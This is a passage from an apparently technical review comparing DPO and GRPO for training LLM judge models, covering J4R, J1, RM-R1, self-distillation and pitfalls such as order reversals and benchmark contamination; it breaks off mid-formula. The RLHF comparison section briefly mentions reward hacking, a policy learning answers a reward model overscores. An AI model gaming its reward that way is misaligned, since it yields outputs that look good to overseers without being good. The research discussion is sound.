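About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs were of this kind. For the Llama judge, adding them to verdict-only training raised consistent accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The judge's rationales also agreed more with human-written reasons, with the agreement score rising from 0.221 to 0.262 on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model scored 0.206.

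The accuracy gain seems fragile, though. When the team averaged the three marks instead of multiplying them, consistent accuracy on RM-Bench was 43.0%, lower than without rationale pairs. Such a large effect from a small change in scoring may mean that results vary a lot between training runs. Sun and colleagues also point out that a better-written rationale may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

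### Checks for a small dataset

A developer with a few thousand pairs can test for all three failures with fairly simple measurements.

All pairs from the same prompt, including both orders of the answers, should go on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. If each prompt has three pairs and a developer holds out a random 10% of the pairs, about 99% of the held-out pairs will share a prompt with a training pair, so the judge could do well on them by memorising the prompts. About 300 held-out prompts, as in Together AI's test, are enough to detect a collapse in performance but not a small improvement.

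Measuring accuracy in both orders matters because accuracy can rise in one order without the judge becoming more reliable. SFT raised the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' Qwen judge by 3.3 points in the original order, but raised its consistent accuracy by only 0.2 points. DPO then raised consistent accuracy by 9.1 points.

It helps to track the probability of the chosen judgement during training. Training software often reports this as the "chosen reward", which is β times the change in log-probability since the start of training. A negative value means the judgement has become less likely. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for policies that use software tools, and found that a positive chosen reward was a better guide to choosing a version than the margin or the share of correctly ordered pairs.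 Con-J's results on Math show that a negative value isn't proof of failure in a judge, but it is a reason to check the verdicts, including the share that a program can't read.

Separating easy pairs from hard ones also helps. *DA-DPO* (2026), a study of policies that work with images and text, held out 10% of its data, grouped the held-out pairs by difficulty and found that ordinary DPO over-optimised the easy ones. The average margin can therefore keep rising because of pairs the model already gets right.

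A judge should also be tested on a benchmark from another source, because held-out pairs from the same source as the training data contain the same shortcuts. The second benchmark should include cases where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, if the judge may be favouring longer answers, the benchmark should include pairs in which the shorter answer is better. The judge can still fail on material unlike either test.

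Sun and colleagues tested whether a judge's rationale changes when an answer does, by making small edits to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs. On the train question, a developer could correct answer B to "1 hour 35 minutes" and check whether the rationale still claims that B subtracted only 15 minutes. With their training method, the share of rationales that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for the Llama judge and from 30.5% to 7.3% for the Qwen judge.

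| Measurements | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| training margin rises, held-out accuracy falls | memorisation | stop earlier or add new prompts |
| held-out accuracy rises, accuracy on the other benchmark falls | a shortcut, or training data that is too narrow | test cases on which the shortcut fails, then rebalance the data |
| accuracy rises, rationales contradict verdicts more often | better verdicts without better reasoning | add pairs with the same verdict but better and worse rationales |
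| chosen judgement becomes less likely, accuracy holds | probably harmless displacement | check for unreadable verdicts and try a stronger likelihood term |

Developers should train the judge at least three times with different random seeds to see how much the result varies by chance. They should also choose when to stop training using one set of prompts and report the final accuracy on another. If ten versions of a judge are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 3 points better than it is. Versions tested on the same prompts tend to share their errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but it can still be as large as many reported gains.

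## Comparison with reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning alternative to DPO depends on which model developers are training. It is RLHF for a policy, the model that answers users, and usually GRPO for a judge, which is rewarded for verdicts that match the labels. A result from one setting is weak evidence about the other, because RLHF depends on a reward model that can be wrong, while a judge in training doesn't need one, since a short program can compare its verdict with the label.

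### DPO and RLHF for training a policy

RLHF with PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a *critic*, which predicts the expected reward so that PPO can measure whether an answer did better than expected. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) gives the resources the critic requires as a reason for newer methods, including GRPO, that do without one. DPO removes both the critic and the reward model, and it trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs instead of sampling new answers.

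DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so the policy gets no feedback on the answers it currently writes. If training makes a bad answer outside the dataset more likely, a policy trained with RLHF will probably write that answer at some point, and an accurate reward model will give it a low score. Nothing in the DPO loss would correct it directly. This may be why, when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a model to refuse unsafe requests, it refused fewer of them than before.

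A separate reward model can also store information that the policy has too few parameters to store. In Gopalan and colleagues' example with three outputs, DPO made the best output less likely because the policy had only one parameter. A reward model with a separate score for each output could learn all three rewards from the same kind of data. Reinforcement learning with β = 10 would then raise the best output's probability from 33% to 35%.

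These advantages depend on the quality of the reward model. Liu and colleagues list two common failures of RLHF: reward hacking, where the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, and mode collapse, where it keeps producing similar answers. They describe DPO as simpler and more stable, but their experiments only compare variants of DPO, so they don't show whether DPO or RLHF produces the better policy.

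Online DPO falls between offline DPO and reinforcement learning. It trains on pairs of answers newly written by the model, so the model gets feedback on its current outputs, as in reinforcement learning. However, sampling these answers takes additional compute, and the judge labelling the pairs may be wrong.

### GRPO on one case

When GRPO trains a judge, it processes the train question as follows:

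1. The judge reads the question and both answers and writes eight judgements, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. A program gives each judgement a reward of 1 if its verdict is "A is better" and 0 otherwise. Suppose six are right.
3. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each judgement's *advantage* is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This is 0.58 for the six right judgements and −1.73 for the two wrong ones.
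4. Training raises the probability of every token in the right judgements and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage.
5. The updated judge writes new judgements of the next cases.

Like PPO, GRPO limits the size of each update. With Xu and colleagues' limit, training stops pushing up the probability of a token in a correct judgement once it is 20% higher than when the judge generated the token. A KL penalty can keep the judge close to the reference model.

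| Right verdicts out of 8 | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight verdicts on a case are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the case provides no learning signal. Qin and colleagues give the strength of GRPO's learning signal as √(p(1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of being right, so the signal is strongest when the judge is right half the time.

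DPO has the same problem with unanimous verdicts, but GRPO can reduce it in two ways. First, it can sample more judgements per case. If the judge has a 5% chance of being right, eight samples will all be wrong 66% of the time, but 32 samples will all be wrong only 19% of the time. Second, GRPO samples again whenever it returns to a case, so a case that was too hard at the start may produce mixed verdicts later.

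DPO and GRPO also differ in what reduces a case's influence. DPO starts every pair at half the maximum weight and lowers the weight as the margin grows. In GRPO, a case's influence depends on how often the current judge gets it right, so a case that the judge already gets right every time has no influence from the start.

### J4R: both orders in one group

Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a response pair as unrelated cases. Xu and colleagues trained J4R, a 7-billion-parameter judge for reasoning questions, with Equivalent Initial State GRPO, which treats the two orders as equivalent because they contain the same information.

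Their training set had about 10,000 response pairs. To build it, the team had three language models answer questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and ReClor, a reading comprehension test, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. For each pair, the judge wrote 32 judgements, 16 with the responses in each order. Each judgement's advantage was the sum of two terms. One compared its reward with the rewards of all 32 judgements, and the other compared it with those of the 16 in the same order.

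Suppose the judge tends to favour whichever answer comes first. On the train question, it is right in 12 of 16 judgements when the correct answer comes first, but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. If every judgement has the right format, the advantages are:

| Position of the correct answer | Verdict | Joint term | Same-order term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | right | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
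| First | wrong | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Second | right | 1.00 | 1.73 | 2.73 |
| Second | wrong | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

Training reinforces correct verdicts most strongly in the harder order, though the same-order term alone would also have this effect. Xu and colleagues argue that the joint term teaches the judge to treat the orders as equivalent. This is not obvious from the formula, because no judgement's reward depends on the verdicts in the other order. Subtracting a different average from the rewards for one prompt makes the update more or less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. The joint term therefore mainly changes how strongly and how noisily the judge learns from each order.

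The team compared several training methods, each starting from CompassJudger-7B, which was already a trained judge. ReasoningJudgeBench is the team's own set of 1,483 pairs, built like JudgeBench but with more kinds of reasoning. Accuracy figures are consistent accuracy, in percent.

| Training | JudgeBench accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench consistency |
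|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.14 | 37.69 | 68.86 | 68.58 |
| SFT | 42.86 | 32.97 | 62.86 | 57.11 |
| DPO | 46.57 | 38.84 | 68.29 | 69.66 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.00 | 41.34 | 73.43 | 75.52 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate cases | 51.71 | 42.01 | 77.71 | 77.95 |
| J4R's method, joint term only | 49.14 | 37.96 | 69.43 | 68.58 |
| J4R's method | 56.86 | 45.04 | 81.14 | 80.51 |

Compared with the starting model, DPO judged nine fewer of JudgeBench's 350 pairs correctly, ordinary GRPO judged ten more, and J4R's method judged 27 more. The first two changes could easily be due to chance. On the larger ReasoningJudgeBench, DPO gained 17 pairs, ordinary GRPO 54, and J4R's method 109. GRPO's advantage over the starting model therefore looks real, while DPO made little difference in either direction.

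J4R's lead over ordinary GRPO is less certain. Its method scored 40.9% on ReasoningJudgeBench with 16 judgements per case, 40.7% with 24, 45.0% with 32 and 44.7% with 64. With 24 judgements, it scored slightly lower than ordinary GRPO did with 32. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method needs large groups of judgements. But the jump of more than four points between 24 and 32 may also mean that results vary a lot between training runs, and the paper reports one run for each setting.

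It is also hard to explain why the joint term fails on its own. Xu and colleagues suggest that it does too little to reinforce good judgements in the weaker order. Their numerical example uses rewards of 1.0 and 0, but their scoring rule can only produce 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5.

### Why this isn't a clean test of DPO

The SFT and DPO judges learned from judgements by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the GRPO judges learned from their own. The GRPO judges therefore differ from the others in the source of their data as well as the training method. The amount of data also differs, since DPO used one right and one wrong judgement per case and GRPO used 32 judgements.

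Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations, that the Llama judgements were unlike anything CompassJudger would write and that the teacher's ability limited what the judge could learn. Their figures support the second. The teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scores 38.84% on ReasoningJudgeBench, exactly the same as the judge after DPO. CompassJudger started only about one point below that score, so it had little to gain from imitating the teacher. SFR-Judge's smallest model used the same teacher and gained almost ten points on the pairwise benchmarks, but it started much further behind.

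A fairer comparison would have CompassJudger write its own judgements for DPO, as Con-J does. Repeating the process once or twice would show how much of GRPO's advantage comes from fresh samples and how much from its loss. Without those controls, the result is stronger evidence against training a good judge on a mediocre teacher's judgements than against DPO.

### J1: GRPO on EvalPlanner's data

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a better-matched comparison by using GRPO on the same set of about 22,000 synthetic response pairs that EvalPlanner used for two rounds of DPO. The table includes two test sets from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), one with human preferences and one with correct and incorrect answers. FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs that test whether answers obey several instructions at once. Results on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are given as consistent accuracy,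 while those on the other test sets use a single order of the responses.

| Benchmark | EvalPlanner 8B (DPO) | J1 8B (GRPO) | EvalPlanner 70B (DPO) | J1 70B (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 53.0 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 42.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
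| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | 48.3 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

GRPO leads in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but most of its leads are much smaller at 70 billion parameters. On JudgeBench, the small DPO judge scored below the untrained Llama model (32.3%), while the GRPO judge scored nearly ten points above it. EvalPlanner also used a different prompt, in which the judge plans before it evaluates. This doesn't explain the gap, because training the small J1 judge with a similar prompt hardly changed its scores.

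One of the paper's side experiments, which penalised wrong verdicts as well as rewarding right ones, gives a rough idea of how much training runs vary. In standard GRPO the penalty should make almost no difference, because rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Yet the small judges trained with and without it differed by 0.1 points on PPE Correctness, 2.6 on RM-Bench, 2.9 on JudgeBench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval. Given these differences, the large judge's leads on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are small enough, or nearly small enough, to be chance. Its lead of 2.7 points on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs, is more convincing, and so are most of the small judge's leads.

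Whitehouse and colleagues also rewarded consistency directly by giving the judge a point only if it was right in both orders. This raised the small judge's consistent accuracy from 42.0% to 45.4% on JudgeBench and from 39.1% to 43.9% on PPE Correctness.

They also trained a pointwise version, which rates each answer separately from 0 to 10. In training, it is rewarded for rating the better answer higher, so it needs no human ratings. It reached 57.7% consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, 12 points more than the best small pairwise judge. Most of this lead comes from the scoring rule, because a judge that never sees both answers can't reverse its verdict when their order is swapped. With half credit for ties and reversals, the pointwise judge scores 61.7% on JudgeBench and the pairwise judge 58.4%. On PPE Correctness, they score 58.5% and 58.3%.

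### JudgeLRM and RM-R1

Neither JudgeLRM nor RM-R1 comes with a DPO baseline, but both compare reinforcement learning with SFT. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 100,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, with GRPO and no SFT stage. The judge gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, and its reward depends on the scores as well as on which answer wins:

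- 1 point for the correct format
- 2 points for ranking the answers as GPT-4 did, or −1.5 for a different ranking
- 1 point if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the scores differ from GPT-4's by at most two points in total
- 0.2 points if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as large as GPT-4's

If GPT-4's scores for the two answers to the train question were 9 and 3, a judge that scores them 8 and 4 earns a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6. Removing the last two terms of the reward lowered the larger judge's agreement with human labels from 78.3% to 75.8%.

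On test cases labelled by GPT-4, GRPO beat SFT by only 0.1 points for the smaller judge and 1.7 for the larger one. On PandaLM, which has about 1,000 cases labelled by people, GRPO led by 7.1 and 4.7 points. SFT may have taught the judges to reproduce GPT-4's labels while teaching them less than GRPO did about quality in general. But JudgeLRM's abilities are also narrow. Xu and colleagues found that the larger JudgeLRM judge scored 33.7% on JudgeBench, below the 38.9% of the model it started from, partly because it had trouble with the output format.

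*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used SFT to prepare a judge for reinforcement learning. Stronger models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote detailed reasoning to support the label in each of 8,700 cases. The judge learned to imitate this reasoning and then trained on more cases with GRPO. For chat questions, the judge writes its own criteria before comparing the answers. For maths and code, it solves the problem first.

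The table gives the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on verdicts alone, all data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| SFT on 8,700 reasoned judgements | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| The same, then GRPO | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Judge models trained on a few thousand judgements with reasoning did better on average than those trained on a much larger set of verdicts without it, and GRPO added another two points. This is useful evidence that small datasets can work, although much stronger models wrote the reasoning and may have passed on some of their ability.

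Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but their RewardBench scores barely support this. GRPO without the SFT stage raised accuracy from 85.8% to 89.5%, or to 90.8% with a better prompt. Adding the SFT stage raised it only to 91.4%, and this further gain is smaller than the benchmark's sampling error. Training stability is a better argument for the SFT stage. The reward rose smoothly when the team trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with that stage, but dropped sharply near the end of training without it.

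### Written feedback that a verdict reward ignores

Annotators often explain in a sentence or two why they preferred an answer, but GRPO with a verdict reward doesn't use these explanations. The reward also gives every token in a judgement the same credit. If a judge picks the wrong poem because it judged on rhyme and the annotator judged on imagery, the low reward doesn't show that the choice of criterion was the mistake. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism and propose a remedy in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*. DPO on judgements sorted by verdict has the same weakness.

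In this method, the same model acts as student and teacher. The student writes a judgement of the case. The teacher processes that judgement token by token, with the annotator's explanation added to its prompt. On the train question, the explanation might be that answer B gets the time wrong. At the point where the judgement names its main criterion, the student might give "clarity" the highest probability, while the teacher gives it to "accuracy". Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at that point, without the explanation ever appearing in the student's prompt.

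The team found that some positions are better to learn from than others. They measured how the explanation changes the model's uncertainty about the next token:

entropy shift = entropy of the student's probabilities − entropy of the teacher's probabilities

Entropy is high when several tokens are about equally likely. If the student gives four criteria equal probability and the teacher gives one 97%, the shift is about 1.2. If the student gives one criterion 83% and the teacher gives four equal probability, the shift is about −0.7. Hong, Yu and colleagues suspect that positive shifts lead the judge to memorise one wording, while negative shifts preserve suitable alternatives. They therefore train only on the 30% of positions with the lowest shift.

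They compared this with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. All the judges trained on a cleaned version of HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset with human explanations. These are the results for a 30-billion-parameter judge:

| Test | Dr. GRPO | Self-distillation, all positions | Self-distillation, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
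| RM-Bench code | 79.7 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| RM-Bench maths | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| RewardBench 2 factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench 2 focus | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| RewardBench 2 maths | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench 2 safety | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Hong, Yu and colleagues summarise this as a gain of 2 to 9 points on subjective tasks, with Dr. GRPO competitive on objective ones. The division is debatable because they count RewardBench 2's factuality and focus domains as subjective, although these test whether an answer is accurate and whether it addresses the question. The written explanations clearly helped in these domains, but perhaps because they specified what to check rather than because the tasks are subjective.

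The benefit of selecting positions is less certain. Ignoring 30% or 50% of positions raised the average by only half a point over using all of them, while ignoring 70% raised it by 2.3 points. The team compared these settings on the same benchmarks it reports, so the gain at 70% may be partly luck. But the proposed selection did better than ignoring a random 70% of positions, which gave 79.6%, and better than keeping the positions with the highest shift, which gave 79.2%. A 4-billion-parameter judge also did best with the proposed selection, at 79.0% against 76.1% for Dr. GRPO.

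In a more practical test, each judge picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with reference answers. The Dr. GRPO judge's picks beat the reference 55.6% of the time, and the picks of the judge trained on selected positions beat it 63.2% of the time.

The method needs explanations that name the deciding reason, but they can be short. With the smaller judge, one or two sentences written by a person worked better than criteria generated by Claude Opus 4.8, which were nearly eight times as long. The team didn't test DPO, so nobody knows how the method compares with the rationale pairs Sun and colleagues used.

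### Con-J against scalar reward models

A developer who needs only a reward for RLHF could train a scalar reward model instead of a generative judge. When Ye and colleagues trained both on the same labels, their generative judge, Con-J, scored clearly higher on Creation (72.4% against 69.4%) but barely higher on Math and Code.

Con-J's lead is not explained by its being given both answers at once, since a scalar model given both did no better than one given a single answer. The scalar model with both answers scored 69.2% on Creation, 84.6% on Math and 69.6% on Code. The rationales don't explain the lead either, since Con-J did just as well on Creation when it gave only verdicts. The remaining explanations are the change in loss and output layer, or variation between training runs.

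Whitehouse and colleagues, however, list results in which a scalar model was more accurate than a generative one. Two DeepSeek models with 27 billion parameters were each trained on 237,000 preference pairs. The scalar model scored 67.5% on PPE, and the generative model scored 62.2%, or 65.2% with a vote over 32 judgements. Generative judges are therefore not reliably more accurate. Their better-supported advantages are a rationale that a person can check and, in Con-J's case, more resistance to biased training data. A scalar model needs much less computation to run because it reads each answer once and generates no text.

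### Compute, data and stability

DPO usually takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but the saving is smaller for judges than for policies because the judgement pairs have to be generated. For J4R's DPO baseline, a 70-billion-parameter model generated 20 judgements of each case, about 200,000 in total. One pass of GRPO over the same cases takes about 320,000 judgements, but from a model a tenth of the size. EvalPlanner generates up to 880,000 judgements for its 22,000 pairs, while J1 generates 220,000 in each pass over the same pairs.

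DPO's practical advantage is that a developer can generate the judgements once and reuse them to try different values of β, losses and random seeds. GRPO has to sample again for every run. GRPO also updates the judge on every judgement it samples, which is 32 per case for J4R, compared with two in a DPO pair. Whitehouse and colleagues used eight A100 graphics processors for their 8-billion-parameter judge and 64 for the 70-billion one. Self-distillation samples fewer judgements, four per case compared with eight for Dr. GRPO, although the teacher also has to process each of the four.

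Longer reasoning also requires more computation. J4R generates about 270 tokens per judgement on JudgeBench, and a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 generates about 1,800. With the computation RM-R1 uses for one judgement, J4R can take a majority vote over 30, which raises its accuracy from 56.9% to 64.9%. RM-R1's accuracy with a single judgement is 54.3%.

Both methods can start from labelled response pairs alone, without handwritten judgements. The smallest dataset used to train any of these GRPO judges is J4R's, with 10,000 pairs. None of the four papers on them measures accuracy at several dataset sizes, so it is unclear whether GRPO would keep its advantage with two or three thousand pairs. Qin and colleagues' judge got worse when they ran GRPO on their small recent set alone, though they may have trained it for too long.

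GRPO also has more settings that a developer can get wrong. Whitehouse and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty for their small judge. When they added a bonus for varied output, the judge wrote longer, more repetitive judgements, and its FollowBenchEval score fell from 48.3% to 42.4%. DPO's main risks are likelihood displacement and overfitting to a fixed set of pairs. A developer can check for both by saving the judge at intervals and testing each version on held-out cases. The same tests would also have caught the late collapse in RM-R1's training.

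## How far a trained judge can be trusted

The 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge scores 92.7% on RewardBench, but Xu and colleagues measured only 46.9% on JudgeBench. The Self-Taught Evaluator based on Llama-3.1-70B scores 90.0% on RewardBench and 48.6% on JudgeBench. The benchmarks differ in content and in scoring. JudgeBench gives credit only when the judge picks the right answer in both orders in which the two answers are shown.

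### Harder content or a stricter rule

A judge's average accuracy in a single order is its consistent accuracy plus half its share of reversals. Xu and colleagues don't report reversals on JudgeBench for these two judges, but they do for ReasoningJudgeBench, their similar set of 1,483 pairs. RISE-Judge reversed itself on 26.8% of pairs there and the Self-Taught Evaluator on 36.7%. The table uses these rates as estimates for JudgeBench, which is reasonable because CompassJudger-7B, J4R's starting model, reversed itself on about 31% of pairs in both sets.

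| | RISE-Judge 32B | Self-Taught Evaluator 70B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 90.0 |
| JudgeBench, one order (estimated) | 60.2 | 66.9 |
| JudgeBench, both orders | 46.9 | 48.6 |
| Points lost to harder content | 32.5 | 23.1 |
| Points lost to the both-orders rule | 13.4 | 18.3 |

Harder content explains about 70% of RISE-Judge's gap and 55% of the Self-Taught Evaluator's. Without the assumption, it must still explain at least 42% and 38%, respectively. A judge that is right in both orders on 46.9% of pairs can have a single-order accuracy of at most 73.4%, averaged over the two orders, because it can be right in only one order on each remaining pair.

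Scalar reward models score each answer alone, so the order of the answers can't affect them. Tan and colleagues tested five of the best models from the RewardBench leaderboard on JudgeBench, where they scored 59% to 64%. The strongest model had reached 97% on RewardBench's maths and code pairs, so its score fell by more than 30 points even though no both-orders rule was involved.

Tan and colleagues suspect that training data inflates those RewardBench scores. The benchmark's maths pairs come from the same source as PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions with the faulty steps marked. Many developers train on PRM800K, including Yu and colleagues, who used it for RISE-Judge. They checked that their data didn't overlap with the test items, but the judge was still trained on the same kind of error.

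Comparing the judges with similar general-purpose models shows how little of their improvement carried over. The last column again adds half the reversals.

| Model | RewardBench | ReasoningJudgeBench, both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87.0 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| RISE-Judge 32B | 92.7 | 42.3 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 84.0 | 38.8 | 55.3 |
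| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 90.0 | 38.6 | 57.0 |

Each trained judge scores about six points higher than its general-purpose counterpart on RewardBench. On the 1,483 pairs in ReasoningJudgeBench, RISE-Judge got one more pair right in both orders than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the Self-Taught Evaluator got three fewer than Llama. The comparison is imperfect because RISE-Judge started from the base version of Qwen and the trained judges used their own prompts. But a real six-point advantage should have been visible on that many pairs.

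Part of the reason may be that judging a hard answer requires much the same knowledge as writing one. Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions as well as judge them. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. Training on easy comparisons can teach a model what to look for, but not how to solve a competition problem. On code, however, all four models were better at writing correct programs than at recognising them, so even a model that can do a task may judge it badly.

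### When the answers change places

J4R's developers designed its training to reduce reversals, and it did. Their published percentages convert into these counts for the 350 JudgeBench pairs:

| Verdicts in the two orders | CompassJudger-7B | J4R, after training |
|---|---|---|
| right both times | 172 | 199 |
| wrong both times | 69 | 85 |
| reversed | 109 | 66 |

J4R became much more consistent when the order of the answers changed, but only slightly better at telling which answer was right. Its average accuracy in a single order rose from 64.7% to 66.3%, far less than its consistent accuracy did. On ReasoningJudgeBench, single-order accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8%.

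The value of this depends on how a developer uses the judge. A developer who shows it each pair once gains less than two points. One who shows it each pair in both orders and sends reversals to a person has 43 fewer cases to review, but 16 more wrong verdicts go through unflagged. Consistency is also a weak sign of correctness here, since about 70% of the consistent verdicts were right both before and after training.

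*FairJudge* describes another kind of inconsistency, between ratings and comparisons. A judge may give answer A a 7 and answer B an 8 when rating them separately, then prefer A when comparing them. Swapping the order of the answers won't reveal this, so a developer who uses both kinds of output has to check the ratings against the comparisons.

### Is a trained judge just a classifier?

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four early judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. They argued that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, which learns to sort cases that resemble its training data and loses its ability to follow other instructions.

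The judges did badly when the format changed. Prometheus was trained to rate single answers, and its ratings on its own test set had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it had to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test set, it was right 25% of the time, or 54% of the time if it rated each answer separately. JudgeLM scored 82% on that set, but its correlation on Prometheus's test set was 0.40.

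Four trained judges, Auto-J, Prometheus, JudgeLM and PandaLM, often ignored instructions. Telling Auto-J and Prometheus to judge one quality, such as factual accuracy, usually made little difference. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept giving the verdict first even when the prompt asked for reasoning before it. On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, the four judges scored between 17% and 47%, and GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

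Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by training three models on JudgeLM's data. A 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its judgements as text scored 82.4%. The same base model with a classification layer instead scored 82.2%, and DeBERTa, an older classifier about 20 times smaller, scored 81.3%.

A small classifier does almost as well as the large judge on the JudgeLM test set, which shows that the test set demands little reasoning. This doesn't prove that the large judge works the same way as the classifier, because different methods can produce the same verdicts on easy cases. The judges also did fairly well on new data in a familiar format. On PandaLM's test set, JudgeLM scored 68.2% and Auto-J 72.2%, compared with 69.0% for PandaLM.

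Later judges avoid some of these problems. The four early judges were trained with SFT, mostly with a fixed prompt. For RISE-Judge, GPT-4o was used to vary the instructions, and the model's RewardBench score changed little across three different prompts, two of them in Chinese. RISE-Judge also averaged 83.4 on seven tests of general ability, against 83.1 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. About a fifth of its training data involved no judging, which probably helped.

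Newer starting models also account for some of the progress. The 8-billion-parameter FairJudge agreed with human labels on 76.8% of PandaLM's test set, while PandaLM scored 65.8% in the same comparison. But FairJudge's starting model scored 69.6% without judge training.

Training can also help on much harder content than the early judges could handle. Tan and colleagues measured 53.4% on JudgeBench for an 8-billion-parameter judge from the company Skywork, compared with 40.9% for the Llama model it started from. Trained judges can therefore do more than classify, although the gains of RISE-Judge and the Self-Taught Evaluator may still be limited to familiar material.

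### What specialising costs

Training a judge on one kind of case can make it worse at others. J4R's training data contained only maths and reading comprehension. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this training on three other benchmarks: HHH (helpfulness and safety), LFQA (long answers to open questions) and InstruSum (summaries).

| Benchmark | CompassJudger-7B before | CompassJudger-7B after J4R training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after J4R training |
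|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 83.26 | 77.83 | 72.40 | 76.47 |
| LFQA | 70.00 | 67.69 | 50.77 | 62.69 |
| InstruSum | 64.23 | 66.91 | 51.82 | 60.83 |

CompassJudger, which was already a trained judge, lost 5.4 points on HHH, or 12 of 221 pairs. Qwen, which had no judge training, improved on all three benchmarks. Xu and colleagues conclude that a weak model still has basic judging skills to learn, whereas a strong one loses some general ability.

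The loss on HHH comes from one training run and is close to the smallest loss detectable with 221 pairs. But Mukherjee and Sitaram saw a similar drop, of almost 15 points on safety items, when they retrained a larger judge. Developers who use a judge to filter unsafe answers should be especially careful, because a judge that has improved at maths may have become worse at spotting unsafe answers, and its maths scores would not show this.

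### Whose preferences the labels represent

A judge's agreement with human labels is harder to interpret when both answers are acceptable than when one is wrong, because people may choose differently depending on what they care about. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the differences a judge detects between two answers from the weight it gives each quality. They collected 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources and had 21 judges choose the better answer in each pair. Each judge also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, with the answers shown in both orders.

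Two judges that preferred different answers still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they preferred the same answer. In one example comparing two home workout plans, all 19 judges found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found plan A more insightful, but the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which plan was better.

Cao and colleagues model each judge's choice with a weighted sum:

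P(judge prefers A) = sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

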